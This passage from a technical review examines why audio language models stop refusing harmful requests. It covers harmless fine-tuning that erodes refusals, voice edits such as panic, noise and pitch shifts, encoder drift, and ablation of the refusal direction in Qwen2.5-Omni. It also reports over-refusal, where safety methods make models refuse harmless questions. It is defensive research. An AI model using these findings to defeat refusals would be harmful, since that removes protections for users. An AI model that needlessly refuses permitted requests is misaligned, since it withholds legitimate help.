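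| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 9.42% | 23.46% | 30.09% | 30.09% (also Whisper) |

Kimi-Audio's 87.12% on AdvBench, the most extreme result in the study, is 453 of 520 requests, up from 24. On SafetyBench, the same fine-tuned model's rate rose much less, from 14.16% to 26.30%. When the training set grew to the closest 50% of questions, the AdvBench rate was 27.50%.

The three models were vulnerable to different kinds of similarity, but it is not always clear which kind did the most damage to each. For Kimi-Audio, it was similar wording. Roh and colleagues consider similarity in Whisper's vectors the main danger for Audio Flamingo 3. However, that model's highest AdvBench rate, 32.12%, came from training on the 75% of questions with the most similar wording, and on SafetyBench, random questions did more damage than those selected by any kind of similarity. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they emphasise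 similar sound, yet selection with the model's own Whisper encoder raised its AdvBench rate further, to as much as 37.69%. Random selection also gave erratic results. Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.38% after training on 25% of the questions, 2.88% after 50% and 32.69% after 75%, so small differences between selections are weak evidence that one is more harmful than another.

Roh and colleagues attribute the differences to how each model passes audio from its encoder to its backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses Whisper's vectors in a projector, Kimi-Audio converts part of the signal into discrete tokens, and Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's output on unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be established from three models that also differ in their training.

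The type of harmless data also matters. Training on a collection of multiple-choice questions raised Kimi-Audio's AdvBench rate to as much as 71.15% but left the other two models within 1.4 points of their starting rates. Training on examples with written-out reasoning raised AdvBench rates by less than a point and lowered SafetyBench rates. With the factual questions, choosing the recordings farthest from harmful requests brought Audio Flamingo 3's rates below their starting levels but didn't reliably protect Qwen2.5-Omni.

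Training on even random samples of the factual questions weakened refusals in most conditions, although the samples came from speakers with many accents. Training a model to answer ordinary questions in many voices evidently does not replace training it to refuse in those voices.

### Missing spoken examples as the cause of the damage

According to Roh and colleagues, the damage occurs because the models inherited their refusals and nobody reinforced them with spoken examples, so a modest amount of spoken training in the other direction could remove them. The results for Audio Flamingo 3 fit this explanation. Training on transcripts of the selected questions lowered its AdvBench rate from 7.69% to 2.12%, while training on the recordings raised it to 20.19%. Qwen2.5-Omni fits less well, because the transcripts raised its rate to 16.35% and the recordings raised it only to 9.42%.

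Text models also lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning, as the same paper notes, even though developers trained those refusals in text. Losing refusals this way therefore does not show that spoken examples were missing. Researchers could test the inheritance account by giving a model spoken safety training and then checking whether fine-tuning on the same harmless recordings still undoes its refusals.

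Roh and colleagues also conclude that the fine-tuned models still detect harm but stop refusing. They computed a refusal direction from refused and answered AdvBench requests and tracked the average projection onto it. In Audio Flamingo 3, the projection at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the 25% of recordings closest in wording, and to 8 after training on the closest 75%. Training on transcripts of the closest 25% left it almost unchanged. In this model, harmful answers rose as the projection fell.

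The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. Before fine-tuning, the model answered only one of the 520 requests harmfully, so one side of the contrast consists of a single request. After audio training, the projection at layer 26 fell from about 310 to 37, yet the model still answered fewer than 10% of the requests harmfully. After text training, the projection was slightly higher, at 42, but harmful answers were more common. The researchers did not measure the projection for Kimi-Audio, which lost the most refusals.

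None of these measurements tests whether the models still detect harm. A frozen encoder gives the backbone the same vectors as before, but the backbone has to identify harmful requests from those vectors, and fine-tuning changed the backbone. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell by at most 5.3 percentage points, which rules out a general collapse but is only weak evidence about harm detection.

Better evidence comes from a written system prompt that told the models to refuse harmful requests. It cut the AdvBench rate from 65.58% to zero in one fine-tuned version of Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 30.09% to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. If the models refused selectively, they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. However, Roh and colleagues report the prompt's effect only on harmful requests, so the prompt may have made the models refuse harmless requests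 more often too. In the ten-model test that accompanies Feng and colleagues' survey, a defensive prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%.

The main experiments used the same synthesiser for every harmful test request, so they cannot show how a change of delivery affects refusal. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas a panicked voice changes only the input, so a model whose refusals weaken after further training could still refuse consistently in every voice.

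In an exploratory test, Roh and colleagues repeated the training that had raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 87.12%, but added background noise to the harmless recordings. After training with café noise, the rate on clean test requests was only 0.96%, and after training with traffic noise it was 18.46%. The training recordings contained the same words each time, so what the model learned from them depended heavily on how they sounded.

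If learning to refuse depends on sound in the same way, training examples in a neutral voice might not protect against harmful requests in a panicked one. This is an inference from one model and two kinds of noise. The two noises shifted the recordings about equally far in the encoder's vectors, so distance alone doesn't explain why their effects differed.

### Adding refusals in speech

If missing spoken examples cause the failures, adding some should help. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested this on three generations of Qwen audio models in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*. They took 700 harmful questions and had GPT-4-Turbo change one to three words in each to produce a harmless version. For example, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them. They converted each question to speech with Google's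 text-to-speech system, using a randomly chosen American English voice. As in Roh and colleagues' experiments, they kept the encoder frozen and changed only the backbone.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of training on such speech. The table shows each model's rate of harmful answers to purely spoken requests and the share of harmless questions it refused.

| Training | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio: needless refusals | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-Omni: needless refusals |
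|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.17% | 1.31% | 8.63% | 1.66% |
| Complete answers | 19.83% | 0.74% | 12.74% | 0.29% |
| First word only, harmless twins | 1.31% | 10.11% | 1.54% | 6.17% |
| First word only, unrelated harmless questions | 0.86% | 16.63% | 1.09% | 8.00% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 1.43% | 16.69% | 2.46% | 34.23% |
| Reshaping representations | 2.40% | 2.06% | 1.66% | 2.17% |

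Training on spoken safety data did not always help. Training Qwen2-Audio on complete answers tripled its rate of harmful answers. Yang and colleagues, who had converted an existing text dataset into speech, attribute this to the shortage of safety datasets designed for audio models. Their dataset also contained harmless questions with ordinary answers, and Roh and colleagues' results suggest that such examples alone can weaken refusals.

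Training only the first word of the answer taught the models to begin with "I" after a harmful question and with an ordinary opening after a harmless one. This removed most harmful answers, but Qwen2-Audio then refused about one in ten harmless questions. When unrelated harmless questions replaced the twins in training, it refused one in six. The twins share most of their words with the harmful questions, which makes an alarming word a less reliable reason to refuse.

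The reshaping method works on the activation from which the model predicts that first word. Yang and colleagues first added a written instruction to refuse, ran the harmful questions through the model, and averaged the differences from the harmless twins:

Δ = average of [h(harmful question with instruction to refuse) − h(harmless twin)]

Each component of Δ raises or lowers the score of "I" as the first word. The researchers kept the components that raised it most and set the rest to zero, which gives a vector s. Training then minimised

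Σ over harmful questions |h_new − (h_old + s)|² + Σ over harmless questions |h_new − (h_old − s)|² + |change in weights|²

where h_old is a question's activation before training and h_new its activation in the model under training. The first sum moves harmful questions towards refusal, and the second moves harmless ones away from it. The last term discourages large changes to the rest of the model. No example answers are needed.

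The gain in safety came with far fewer needless refusals than the other methods produced. The share of needless refusals rose by an average of 0.88 percentage points across the three models. In a separate test of spoken conversation, the scores of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni barely changed, but the score of the oldest model, Qwen-Audio, fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10.

These results show that a few hundred spoken examples can strengthen refusals. They don't show that the original models were trained without any, since extra examples could also help a model that had too few. A simple lack of spoken refusal examples would not produce the pattern seen in Qwen2-Audio before the added training. It gave harmful answers to 10.93% of typed requests, 6.17% of purely spoken ones, and 28.11% of those that combined a spoken question with a written instruction to answer it.

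Reshaping also reduced Qwen2-Audio's rate for typed requests, from 10.93% to 2.80%, even though the training questions were spoken. The training did include some text, because each recording came with a short written instruction. If refusal training can carry over from speech to text, it might also carry over from one voice to another, but Yang and colleagues did not test that. They trained only on voices with an American accent, and did not alter delivery or try voices from outside the training set.

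### The missing test on unseen voices

A limited search found no study that trains refusals on varied voices and then tests them on unseen ones. Such a study would be the most direct test of the narrow-data explanation. OpenAI's check of GPT-4o comes closest, but OpenAI does not say whether the 27 test voices were absent from training, and it does not compare the model with a version trained on fewer voices.

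A suitable experiment would train two copies of one model on the same requests, with the same number of recordings. One copy would be trained on a single neutral voice, and the other on many speakers, emotions, speeds and backgrounds. The test would use new speakers and at least one delivery, such as panic, that neither copy had encountered. It would also need to include harmless requests in the same voices and check that both copies understood the words.

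If the varied copy refused more reliably in the unseen panicked voice without refusing more harmless requests, training on more voices would be an effective remedy. That result would also make narrow data a more likely cause of the failure, although new training can sometimes compensate for a fault with a different cause. If the varied copy improved only on voices it was trained on, developers would need training examples of each voice. If neither copy improved, the number of voices would probably not be the main problem.

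Most existing test sets could not reveal the difference, because they also consist of synthetic speech. The survey by Feng and colleagues describes a family of benchmarks that convert written requests to speech with text-to-speech systems. Aloufi and colleagues use one synthesis configuration for every category of harm, equalise loudness and limit duration. These controls make sense for comparing speech with text because they keep other differences small, but they exclude most of the variation that matters here.

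Synthetic speech may also give a model an unintended cue to refuse. Roh and colleagues found that WavLM's vectors for synthetic harmful requests formed a tight cluster, well apart from those for natural recordings of harmless questions. They attribute the separation to traces left by the synthesiser. A model trained on harmful requests in synthetic speech and ordinary questions in human speech could learn to refuse partly because a voice sounds synthetic. It would then do better in tests that use synthetic speech than with real users. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same text-to-speech system for harmful and harmless questions. The small tests with human speakers have so far found rates close to those for synthetic speech, so there is no sign yet that existing models depend on this cue.

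## How edits change the speech representation

A change of delivery can affect a model's answer only if the speech encoder passes on some trace of it. Although the correct transcript is the same whether the speaker whispers or shouts, training an encoder for transcription doesn't penalise it for keeping pitch or loudness. Some of this information probably helps with transcription. The vocal folds don't vibrate in a whisper, so the encoder needs other cues to tell "b" from "p", and an encoder that can tell traffic from speech should make fewer mistakes on a busy street.

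In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about delivery remains in the speech representation. They used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered, and averaged each recording's vectors over time. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to classify the style using three of the speakers and tested it on the fourth, so it couldn't rely on recognising a familiar voice. In Whisper-large-v2, accuracy rose from 50% at the first layer to 83% at layer 24 and was still 82% at the last, compared with 14% for guessing.

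Converting audio to vectors mostly removes fine detail. The mel-spectrogram leaves out the exact shape of the sound wave, and the encoder's vectors blur anything shorter than about 40 milliseconds. Pitch, pace and background noise extend over longer stretches, so the vectors can still capture them.

### Measuring drift

To measure drift for an edit, researchers compare the encoder's output for the clean recording with its output for the edited one. Let h_1 to h_T be the vectors for the clean recording. Their average is

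e = (h_1 + … + h_T) / T

and e′ is the same average for the edited recording. The drift is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages:

d(e, e′) = 1 − (e·e′) / (|e| |e′|)

This measure is 0 when the averages point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. *Quieter Than the Room* (Kovalev and Manocha, 2026) used it on eight speech encoders, including two versions of Whisper.

Averaging over time makes recordings of different lengths comparable. A four-second request gives about 100 vectors, while the same request at 1.5 times the speed gives about 67. But the average loses the order of events and dilutes brief ones. If making the first second of the four-second request louder shifts each of its 25 vectors by v, the average moves by only v/4. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel completely, and a vector for a pause counts as much as a vector for a word.

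An encoder also spreads the effect of a local change. Kovalev and Manocha added noise only in the pauses, then averaged the speech vectors whose own stretch of sound contained no noise. The drift in this average was typically 28% of the drift across all vectors. The effect weakened with distance from the noise and levelled off about 200 milliseconds away.

Recordings of 24 actors repeating the same sentences in several emotions provide a scale for judging whether a drift is large. The largest average distance between two deliveries was 6.5 to 8.2 times the smallest average distance between repeated takes of one delivery, depending on the encoder. A change of emotion can therefore move the vectors much further than repeating the sentence does. Continuous noise in the pauses moved Whisper's vectors as far as a repeated take did, even when the noise was 4 to 18 decibels quieter than the recording's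 estimated background. Some drift is normal when processing speech, so drift alone is not a sign of danger.

Larger drift goes with worse performance in some comparisons but not in others. When Kovalev and Manocha played seven sounds throughout the recordings, the sounds that caused more drift also did more damage to speech recognition and three other tasks (average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). But at a moderate noise level, dense sounds such as church bells caused more drift in the pauses than when they overlapped the speech, even though they raised the word error rate by only 0.5 percentage points in the pauses, compared with 5.6 over the speech. None of the four tasks involved refusing, but the result suggests that drift should not be treated as a general measure of harm.

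### Why a large drift can leave refusal intact

A shift changes a linear score only to the extent that it runs along the score's direction, as with the projection on the refusal direction. Cosine drift does not take that direction into account, and Kovalev and Manocha suggest this as a reason for the mismatch.

To compare drift with projection, suppose r = (1, 0) and a model refuses when a request's projection on r is at least 0.5. A clean harmful request at (0.8, 0.1) has a projection of 0.8, so the model refuses it.

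| Shift caused by the edit | New position | Distance moved | Cosine drift | Projection on r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.9) | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.8 | Refusal |
| (−0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.4 | Answer |
| (−0.4, −0.05) | (0.4, 0.05) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 | Answer |

The shift of (0, 0.9) produces about five times as much cosine drift as the shift of (−0.4, 0.1), but only the smaller shift removes the refusal. Cosine drift also doesn't measure changes in length. The edit in the last row halves the vector's length without changing its direction, so the drift is zero, but the projection still falls below the threshold.

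In a real model, the drift starts in the encoder, but the refusal direction r is in the backbone. The projector and the backbone's earlier layers process the drift first, and they may shrink it, enlarge it, or turn it towards or away from r.

### Where edited recordings group together

Cheng and colleagues examined this later processing in three models from their Jailbreak-AudioBench test: the highly robust Qwen2-Audio, the moderately robust MiniCPM-o-2.6 and the vulnerable SALMONN-7B. For clean and edited versions of the openly harmful requests, they collected the encoder's output and the backbone's activations at layers 0, 8, 16 and 24 and at the last layer. They then plotted these vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws each recording as a point on a plane and is designed to place recordings with similar vectors close together.

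In all three models, the encoder's outputs grouped mainly by type of edit. Two different requests over crowd noise were more likely to be neighbours than a noisy and a clean version of the same request.

The models differed after that. By layer 8 of Qwen2-Audio, the recordings were grouped by meaning. Edited versions then moved closer to the clean ones, and at layer 31 the types of edit were barely separate. In MiniCPM-o, the change from grouping by edit to grouping by meaning began earlier but never finished, and the points were still somewhat scattered at the last layer, 27. SALMONN-7B kept the types of edit apart at every layer up to 31.

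Cheng and colleagues also made separate plots for each family of edits, to compare settings such as a pitch shift of four semitones with one of eight. Each of the three models showed the same pattern as before in these plots, and again when the researchers used UMAP, another plotting method. They conclude that Qwen2-Audio resists edited speech because its later layers normalise it, and that SALMONN-7B is vulnerable because its layers do not.

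Edits shifted the encoder's output in the robust model as well as in the vulnerable one, so this drift alone cannot explain why some models fail. How the later layers process the drift may matter more.

Some of the edits were large, so it isn't surprising that all three encoders separated them. Cheng and colleagues shifted the pitch of whole recordings by four or eight semitones. Raising a 200-hertz voice by eight semitones would bring it to about 317 hertz. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) classes shifts of one or two semitones as natural variation in expression, and shifts of four to eight as large enough to change the apparent source of the sound. By that standard, the pitch edits resemble a change of speaker more than a change of mood. The noise edits were probably much milder. Cheng and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio as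 −30 decibels, which would drown out the speech, so they presumably mean that the noise was 30 decibels quieter than the speech.

### How far the plots support the inference

A t-SNE plot is a poor measure of the size of a drift. The method converts the distances between vectors into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions to match those probabilities as closely as possible. It preserves which points are near each other, but the width of a gap between two groups has no fixed meaning, and the plot can change with the method's settings. UMAP also prioritises neighbours, so its agreement with t-SNE is not fully independent confirmation.

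A model may still represent an edit even when the edited and original recordings merge in a plot. Suppose that two versions of one request are always 1 unit apart and that two different requests are always at least 5 units apart. Every recording's nearest neighbours will then be other versions of the same request, so the plot will group recordings by meaning. But if noise always shifts the activations by 1 unit in the same direction, a probe can still detect the noise perfectly. If that shift is opposite to the refusal direction, it can also weaken refusal.

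Qwen2-Audio appears to keep information about how speech is delivered. In Koduru and colleagues' experiment, probes identified the speaking style with 82% accuracy at the best encoder layer, 79% after the projector, and 78% to 80% at every layer of the backbone. Billa's earlier probes could also partly recover pitch at the last layer. The later layers of Qwen2-Audio may therefore make meaning more prominent without erasing delivery. However, Koduru and colleagues used natural speaking styles, and crowd noise or a raised pitch may not leave the same kind of trace.

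Koduru and colleagues also compared styles with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly a model arranges the same set of sentences in two conditions. In Whisper, every pair of styles scored between 0.92 and 1. In Qwen2-Audio, the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 at the projector and dropped further in the backbone. Koduru and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the representations are close together. But CKA subtracts each style's average first, so it ignores any shift that is the same for every sentence. Whisper's representations could therefore have shifted considerably despite the high scores. The falling scores in Qwen2-Audio suggest that style affects different sentences differently in the backbone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its layers simply cancel the change.

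The comparison of models is also weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six by chance. The models also have different backbones and training, and these differences could explain both the plots and the refusals.

Whether the models that merge edited recordings more completely are also more robust depends on how robustness is measured. Across the 20 edits of openly harmful requests, the attack success rate rose or fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points for Qwen2-Audio, 2.9 for MiniCPM-o and 13.3 for SALMONN-7B. Qwen2-Audio's behaviour therefore changed more than MiniCPM-o's, although its edited recordings merged more completely. Qwen2-Audio still counts as robust because nearly all its changes were decreases.

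Some edits raised the attack success rate on SALMONN-7B, and others lowered it. Raising the pitch in steps lowered it sharply, even though the representations of these recordings also stayed separate from those of the clean ones. Separation in the backbone may make a model's behaviour more sensitive to an edit, but it does not determine whether the model refuses less.

Qwen2-Audio's label is also questionable because the model gave many more harmful answers when the voice sounded panicked in Qian and Li's experiment. Either their panicked recordings do not merge with the neutral ones in the later layers, or they do merge and refusal fails anyway. Running the same kind of layer analysis on their recordings would show which. So far, the evidence supports the claim that edits change the encoder's output in models that behave very differently, but there is too little evidence to conclude that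 merging in the later layers protects a model.

### Keeping harmful and harmless speech apart

Whether a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones may matter more than whether it groups speech by edit. A model needs this separation to refuse selectively, and it could make it separately for noisy speech and clean speech. Peng and colleagues examined this separation in the first version of JALMBench, which had 50 harmful requests. They made t-SNE plots of last-layer activations for these requests, harmless counterparts, and versions reworded to persuade the model. Each request appeared as text and as ordinary synthetic speech.

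In LLaMA-Omni, an open audio language model, all three kinds of spoken request lay close together, while the written ones formed separate groups. The model gave harmful answers to 1 of the 50 written requests and 33 of the 50 spoken ones. Qwen2-Audio uses the same audio encoder, according to Peng and colleagues, but separated the spoken requests more clearly and gave harmful answers to only 2 of them.

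Two models with the same kind of encoder can refuse very differently, which supports the view that the later stages matter more than the encoder. Peng and colleagues conclude that LLaMA-Omni's developers did not align it well enough for audio. This is plausible, but the two models also have different backbones.

The third model, GLM-4-Voice, converts sound into discrete tokens. Its representations of spoken and written requests were close together, and it gave harmful answers to 5 written and 6 spoken requests. Peng and colleagues suggest that this closeness lets some of the safety of text carry over to speech. But discrete tokens do not guarantee similar safety in speech and text. Spirit LM also uses them, and it gave harmful answers to 34 written requests but only 15 spoken ones.

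The plots have the usual limits of t-SNE, and they compare text with speech, not one delivery with another. A plot comparing deliveries would include harmful and harmless requests in both calm and panicked voices. If panic moved both kinds of request by the same amount, they would stay equally far apart. If it moved the harmful requests towards the harmless ones, the model would have more trouble telling them apart.

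### Delivery information from layer to layer

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, traced delivery and meaning through the 28 backbone layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Probes could read the speaker's age, gender and emotion well in layers 0 to 6, but their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. Probes for the intent of a spoken command, such as turning a light on, did poorly up to layer 6, improved sharply at layer 7 and declined from layer 15.

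They also measured the similarity between recordings of the same question in a child's voice and an adult's. Cosine similarity rose steadily from layer 7 to layer 14. When a single synthetic voice stated the speaker's age instead ("I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old"), the similarity between the two versions dropped at layer 7 and reached a low point at layer 14. The middle layers brought different voices closer together while moving different statements apart. These similarities are better evidence of merging than a t-SNE plot because they are computed from the original vectors. However, the comparison covers only 70 questions, and switching from an adult to a child changes the speaker, not the tone.

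For Qwen2.5-Omni, these results partly conflict with those of Koduru and colleagues, whose probes still identified the speaking style with 74% accuracy at the last layer, down from 81% after the projector. The two teams probed for different things. Whispering and laughter change the sound throughout a recording and may be easier to detect than a speaker's age. Yang, Wang and colleagues also used only 100 recordings for each category, which is few for a probe on activations with thousands of dimensions. The safest conclusion is that information about delivery weakens in this model's later layers, though whether it almost disappears probably depends on the kind of delivery.

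A model without a speech encoder shows a similar progression. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-4-12B, which maps each 40-millisecond slice of the raw waveform straight into the backbone's input space. A linear probe could not read pitch from that input at all. By layer 4, a probe accounted for 93% of the variation in pitch, but this fell to 46% at layer 24 and 24% at layer 48, the last layer. Loudness was most readable at layer 5 and almost unreadable at the end.

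The probe's score for identifying individual speech sounds fell even more, from a peak of 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.13 by layer 24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model may be discarding acoustic detail of every kind once it has identified the words, so the fact that pitch becomes harder to read in the later layers doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned to ignore tone in particular. Rahul and colleagues studied the base model, before any training to follow instructions, so we can't draw conclusions about its refusals from their results.

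All three teams read or averaged activations only at the audio positions, but the first word of an answer depends on the activation at the last position of the whole input. An earlier layer can copy information about delivery to that last position before the information fades at the audio positions, and these probes would not detect the copy.

The opposite error is also possible, because a probe may find information that the model does not use. When Koduru and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to describe the tone, it named the right style for only 20% of the recordings, although probes could read the style from its last layer about four times as often. The model recognised 1% of the whispers. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in leading models, which usually identified a cue such as a child's voice when asked about it directly but often failed to take it into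 account in an ordinary answer.

Tone could affect refusal even in a model that recognizes tone poorly. A panicked voice, for example, could reduce the projection on the refusal direction without the model classifying the speaker as frightened. Koduru and colleagues tried to separate words from style by retraining Qwen2-Audio's projector to keep the style and suppress the words. The model's descriptions of tone then depended slightly less on the words, but also less on the style. They conclude that the encoder stores words and style in overlapping dimensions. If so, changing one could easily disturb how the model processes the other. One failed training run is weak evidence for this overlap, especially since style had almost no influence on the descriptions before the retraining.

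### Stronger emotion and larger drift

In its simplest form, the drift explanation predicts that refusals weaken as drift grows. If stronger emotion causes more drift, strong emotion should produce the most harmful answers. Kovalev and Manocha's measurements suggest that stronger emotion often does cause more drift, at least for fear. In every encoder for which they calculated the range, the two deliveries farthest apart included strongly fearful speech.

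The emotion experiments by Feng, Liu and colleagues do not consistently match the prediction. Very angry speech was the worst case for MiniCPM-o, as predicted, but mild disgust was the worst for SALMONN-13B, and medium intensity was the worst for half of the ten models.

Taking the direction of the drift into account is not enough to explain a peak at medium intensity. Suppose that an emotion always shifts the activation h along the same vector v, and that its intensity k sets only the length of the shift. The projection is then

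(h + kv)·r = h·r + k(v·r)

As k grows, the projection can only fall steadily, rise steadily or stay the same. If low projections lead to harmful answers, the worst case should be the weakest or the strongest emotion, never the one in between.

A real peak at medium intensity would need a further explanation. The direction of the shift might change as the emotion grows, for instance because a very frightened voice becomes breathy or breaks as well as rising in pitch. Or the model might fail to recognize the words in the most emotional recordings. To test these explanations, researchers would have to measure the drift and the projection for the same recordings at each intensity, and check whether the model recognized the words correctly. Most of the differences are small, so they should first repeat the experiment to see whether the peak is real.

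## Whether clean speech reaches the refusal direction learned from text

A panicked voice might defeat refusal because speech in general triggers the backbone's refusal mechanism only weakly. A calm recording would then be barely enough to cause a refusal, and almost any disturbance could prevent it. The best first test of this idea is unedited speech, which differs from a typed request only in its medium.

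Refusal rates show little sign that models are generally worse at refusing spoken requests than typed ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, tested three models on HarmBench requests, both typed and in a synthetic voice. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 81.3% of the typed requests and 83.5% of the spoken ones, MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused 77.8% and 76.3%, and Baichuan-Omni-1.5 refused 83.7% and 79.3%. In *VoxSafeBench*, a different team, Wang and colleagues, also found that models kept refusing openly harmful requests in audio, and that the Gemini models refused slightly more of them in audio than in text. LLaMA-Omni is a clear exception, as it gave far more harmful answers to speech than to text in JALMBench.

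A model could refuse text and speech at similar rates and still have learned a separate way to refuse speech, with its own weaknesses. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to find out whether it uses the same mechanism for both.

### How Foo and Lee set up the test

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three public collections, 498 of them from AdvBench. They paired each one with a harmless request about the same subject, generated from a template. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how incident responders contain it. A single synthetic voice read all 1,176 requests.

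Their main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers. At each layer they tested, they computed the refusal direction from the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. They fitted the direction on ten categories and measured its effect on the 238 pairs in the other four (drugs, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and fraud). Testing on separate categories keeps the direction from succeeding only because it fits the prompts used to compute it.

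They then removed the direction at one layer at a time, at every position in the sequence, and rescaled each activation to its original length. The outcome was the change in the refusal margin G, the combined score of the refusal openers minus that of the compliance openers:

ΔG = G after removal − G before removal

G is a logarithm of odds, so the average margin of 6.85 before any removal means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal opener. A change of −7.10 divides the odds by about 1,200, which leaves the two kinds of opener almost equally likely.

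| Where the direction was removed in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in the refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of the main sites. When Foo and Lee held out one category at a time instead of four, the effect at layer 16 was −7.53. The effect was strongest from layers 15 to 18 and was still about half its maximum at layer 26.

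The refusal margin therefore depends on a direction in the middle and later layers of the backbone, and hardly at all on the corresponding direction in the projector's output. The audio pathway still matters because it delivers the request. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros for 16 recordings, the model no longer received the request and the margin fell by 4.7. But harmfulness may not yet form a single direction in the projector's output. Foo and Lee looked for one by averaging the projector's vectors over time, so they could have missed a signal that depends on the order of the sounds or is spread over many dimensions. They also removed a direction inside the encoder without effect, but only 2% to 3% of the removed component would have remained after the encoder's final steps anyway, so the result is weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter.

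Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin more than removing the sound did. The two figures come from different sets of recordings, but the comparison suggests that the direction encodes more than the harmfulness of the request, possibly including part of the model's general tendency to begin an answer with a refusal word.

### Why harm is readable at layer 8 but removing it there changes little

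A request's projection on the direction at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Foo and Lee measured the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was at least 0.997 at every backbone layer in their main test, yet removing the direction at layer 8 had only about one seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16.

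Part of the explanation may be that the near-perfect score at layer 8 reflects the wording of the prompts. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so a direction could separate them by phrasing, which need not affect whether a model refuses.

The model may also restore the information after the removal. Subtracting the direction from every activation at layer 8 leaves almost no average difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last position, at least for the prompts used to fit the direction. But at the positions that hold the spoken words, the same information may lie along other directions, which the removal does not affect. Later layers can then copy it back to the last position. Research on text models offers some support for this. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations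 at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the template text that follows it cluster by whether the model refuses. Foo and Lee fitted their direction at the end of the whole prompt.

If later layers restore the information, removing it from several layers in a row should work better than removing it from one. Foo and Lee removed the directions of layers 8 to 15 together, and the margin fell by 6.01, or 85% of the effect at layer 16 in the same run. This fits the restoration account, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so most of the drop could have come from that layer. Stopping the joint removal at layer 12 or 13 would be a better test.

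The small effect at layer 8 could mean that the model doesn't use the information at that layer, or that it uses the information but has other copies of it. The layer would be irrelevant to refusal only in the first case. So Foo and Lee claim to have found where the margin depends on a single direction, not where the model determines that it should refuse.

Researchers encountered the same problem with probes long before audio language models existed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the model as a main limitation of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a model may hold information it never uses again, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

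In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one text model, Gemma-2-9B, as it labeled statements true or false. They broke its activations down into thousands of features, then compared the 200 that a truth probe relied on most with the 200 that most affected the model's answer. Only 22 features were on both lists. Removing features that appeared on both lists changed the answer for 10.5% of statements on average. Removing an equal number that appeared only on the probe's list changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. The probe's top features therefore had some effect on the answer, but its ranking was a poor guide to which features the model used.

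They also cite an earlier argument that such a removal must be complete, leaving no other copy of the information, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact. The removal at layer 8 may be incomplete, and the one at layer 16 may not be selective, because it also affects how readily the model refuses harmless requests.

Similarly, even if a probe detects harm equally well in calm and panicked speech, refusal may not work equally well in both.

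### A direction fitted on text works on speech

Foo and Lee also passed the same prompts to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text and computed a second direction from those activations. At layer 16, removing this text direction while the model processed the recordings had 99% of the effect of removing the direction fitted on speech. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction.

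The text and speech directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, which corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees. Even at that angle, the text direction can replace the speech direction almost completely. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the refusal margin depends only on the first of two coordinates. Let the text direction be (1, 0) and the speech direction (0.76, 0.65), and suppose harmful requests in each medium differ from harmless ones by exactly that medium's direction.

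| Input | Direction removed | Difference left | Drop in the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Speech direction | (0, 0) | 0.76 |
| Speech | Text direction | (0, 0.65) | 0.76 |
| Text | Text direction | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Text | Speech direction | (0.42, −0.49) | 0.58 |

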